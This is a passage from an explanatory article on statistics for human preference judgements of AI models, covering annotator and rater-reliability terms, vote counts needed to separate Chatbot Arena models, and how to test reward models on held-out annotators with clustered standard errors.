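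The model has no term for the individual participant. Two people of the same age, ethnicity and politics get identical predictions, even if one always prefers short answers and the other long ones. If one of them cast 50 votes, the model would treat them as coming from 50 different people in the same group.

This omission probably does little harm in HUMAINE. Each comparison involved five questions, so the 119,890 judgements amount to about one comparison per participant. People could take part more than once, but most can't have done so often. With so few repeats, the researchers couldn't have estimated individual tastes well anyway.

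The same model would be a poor choice for a dataset with few annotators. In the example with 20 annotators and 500 labels each, suppose demographics explained a tenth of the variation in taste. Including them would reduce the true standard error only from 0.114 to about 0.108, while the naive standard error would stay at 0.020.

### Reliability terms

A different kind of rater term measures how carefully someone votes. Careless voting can change rankings. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the labels in a public Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones, two of the three models they tracked moved five places in the ranking.

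Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1. With probability $q_r$ the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, using scores shared by everybody, and otherwise flips a coin:

$$P(r\text{ picks A over B})=q_r\,\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)+\frac{1-q_r}{2}.$$

The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each vote was a real judgement and updating the scores and qualities. On image-compression data from unscreened raters, it identified the reference ranking's top method in 61% of resamples, compared with 24% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without the quality term. With screened raters, both models identified the top method in at least 98.9% of resamples.

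Like the reliability models described earlier, this model treats unusual tastes as carelessness. If the shared scores favour A, no value of $q_r$ makes a rater more likely to pick B than A, so a rater who consistently prefers B gets a quality near zero.

The model may even ignore the majority. Suppose everyone votes many times in the earlier population, where 70% mildly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. Without priors, the best fit treats the 70% as voting at random, because the 30% vote more consistently. It gives B a lead of 3 or more, although the average utility difference is only 0.2 and A wins more votes. In practice the algorithm might settle on the opposite solution, which ignores the 30%. Neither solution recovers the average utility or the share who prefer A.

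Telling carelessness from disagreement is hard in practice too. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed students unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, and the students still agreed very little. A reliability term is therefore better suited to tasks with a fairly clear right answer than to matters of taste.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, include both kinds of difference. Judge k's score for response j is

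$$S_{kj}=\gamma_k\mu_j+U_k\cdot V_j.$$

The consensus score is $\mu_j$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly the judge follows it. The second term multiplies the judge's tastes $U_k$ by the response's features $V_j$, much like the random tastes in panel mixed logit. In one example, a coding expert prefers a correct but terse answer, while two general judges prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. All three have the same $\gamma_k$, so only the second term can explain the disagreement. The correct answer's pooled chance of winning is 31%, and more votes from the same judges would only make that estimate more precise.

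Yu and colleagues also derive confidence intervals, but only for a fixed panel of judges. The intervals don't cover the extra uncertainty from hiring a different panel, even though the model has a term for each judge's taste.

### How many judgements are enough

Someone planning an evaluation needs to know how many votes to collect. Lee gives a simple rule for detecting a preference with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level:

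$$n\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2},$$

where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. Halving the distance quadruples the number of votes. Among 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 votes each, Lee found six with win rates within 10 points of even. The median distance in those six was 7.2 points, which requires about 500 independent votes.

In a dataset of comparisons between AI-written programs, 41% of model pairs were also this close. Margins tended to be larger on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, because preferences varied less from prompt to prompt. A curated set of prompts can therefore make a difference between models easier to detect, but the margin may differ on ordinary users' prompts.

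Lee also calculated how correlation changes the requirement. If all the votes belong to one cluster, the number needed rises from $n_0$ to

$$n=\frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1-n_0\rho}.$$

For a 55% win rate, $n_0$, the number of votes needed if they are uncorrelated, is 1,051. A correlation of 0.0001 raises the requirement to 1,174 votes, and at 0.001 no number of votes is enough. These figures are a worst case for a public site because they assume that one person casts every vote. With J annotators who vote equally often, the denominator becomes $1-n_0\rho/J$. With seven annotators, about 1,235 votes would be enough if ρ were 0.001, but no number would be enough if it were 0.01. On a site with 2.7 votes per person, about 1,230 votes would be enough even at ρ = 0.1.

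Lee concludes that many comparisons are inconclusive because the margins are small, not because votes are dependent. Lee's evidence is that the standard errors hardly changed when the Chatbot Arena votes were clustered by prompt. But over 99.9% of the prompt clusters contained only one vote, so clustering could have made little difference. The check also didn't group votes by user, so it can't rule out correlation between one person's votes.

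### Testing a reward model on new people

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out labels it predicts correctly. If they choose the held-out labels at random, the same annotators will appear in both the training and test data. This is a fair test of how well the model predicts those annotators' next labels. A test of how well it predicts new people's labels should include only annotators who gave no training labels.

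The difference can be large for a model with annotator effects. In the earlier population, half of the annotators prefer caution and half prefer bluntness. A model that has learned each annotator's type correctly predicts 80.6% of that annotator's further labels. For a new annotator with no labels, its best strategy is to always predict the cautious answer, which is correct 57.5% of the time.

A pooled model can also look more accurate than it is if there are few annotators. If only seven of the 20 training annotators happen to like caution, the pooled loss favours the blunt answer, as in the earlier example. That answer matches 51.7% of those annotators' labels but only 42.5% of the public's. More test labels from the same 20 people wouldn't reveal the error.

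Prompts also need to be held out if the claim covers new prompts. The strictest test uses only labels that held-out annotators gave on held-out prompts, and training excludes all labels from those annotators or on those prompts. If all annotators label the same prompts, holding out a fifth of each leaves 4% of the labels for testing and 64% for training, so 32% go unused. With few annotators, a developer can divide them into five groups, hold out each group in turn and retrain each time. A personalised model should receive a few labels from each held-out annotator before predicting the rest, as in Barreto and colleagues' test on new simulated raters.

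The interval for test accuracy should treat each annotator's labels as a block. Let $c_{it}$ be 1 if the model predicts annotator i's t-th label correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat a$ be the overall accuracy on N labels from J annotators. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{J}{J-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{J}\Big[\sum_t (c_{it}-\hat a)\Big]^2.$$

Suppose 20 held-out annotators give 100 labels each and the model predicts 70% of them correctly. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If the model's true accuracy varies across people with a standard deviation of 8 points, the correct standard error is about 2.1, and the 95% interval is 70% ± 4.3 instead of ± 2.0.

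To compare two reward models, the developer should apply the same formula to the difference in correctness on each label. Some people are hard for both models to predict, and subtracting removes that shared difficulty. Suppose the second model scores 73% on the same data, the two differ in correctness on 15% of labels, and the improvement varies across annotators with a standard deviation of 3 points. The interval for the improvement is then about 3 ± 2.3 points. Treating the two accuracies as unrelated would give ± 6.1 points, which is too wide to detect the improvement.

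Resampling annotators is an alternative to the formula. Aczel and colleagues used it to test how stable their rankings were, with 10,000 resamples of raters for most datasets. For a finished reward model it takes little compute, because the developer only has to recalculate the accuracy for each resample. The resulting interval covers the choice of test annotators but not training annotators, so to show that one training method is better than another, the developer would also have to retrain on different groups of people.
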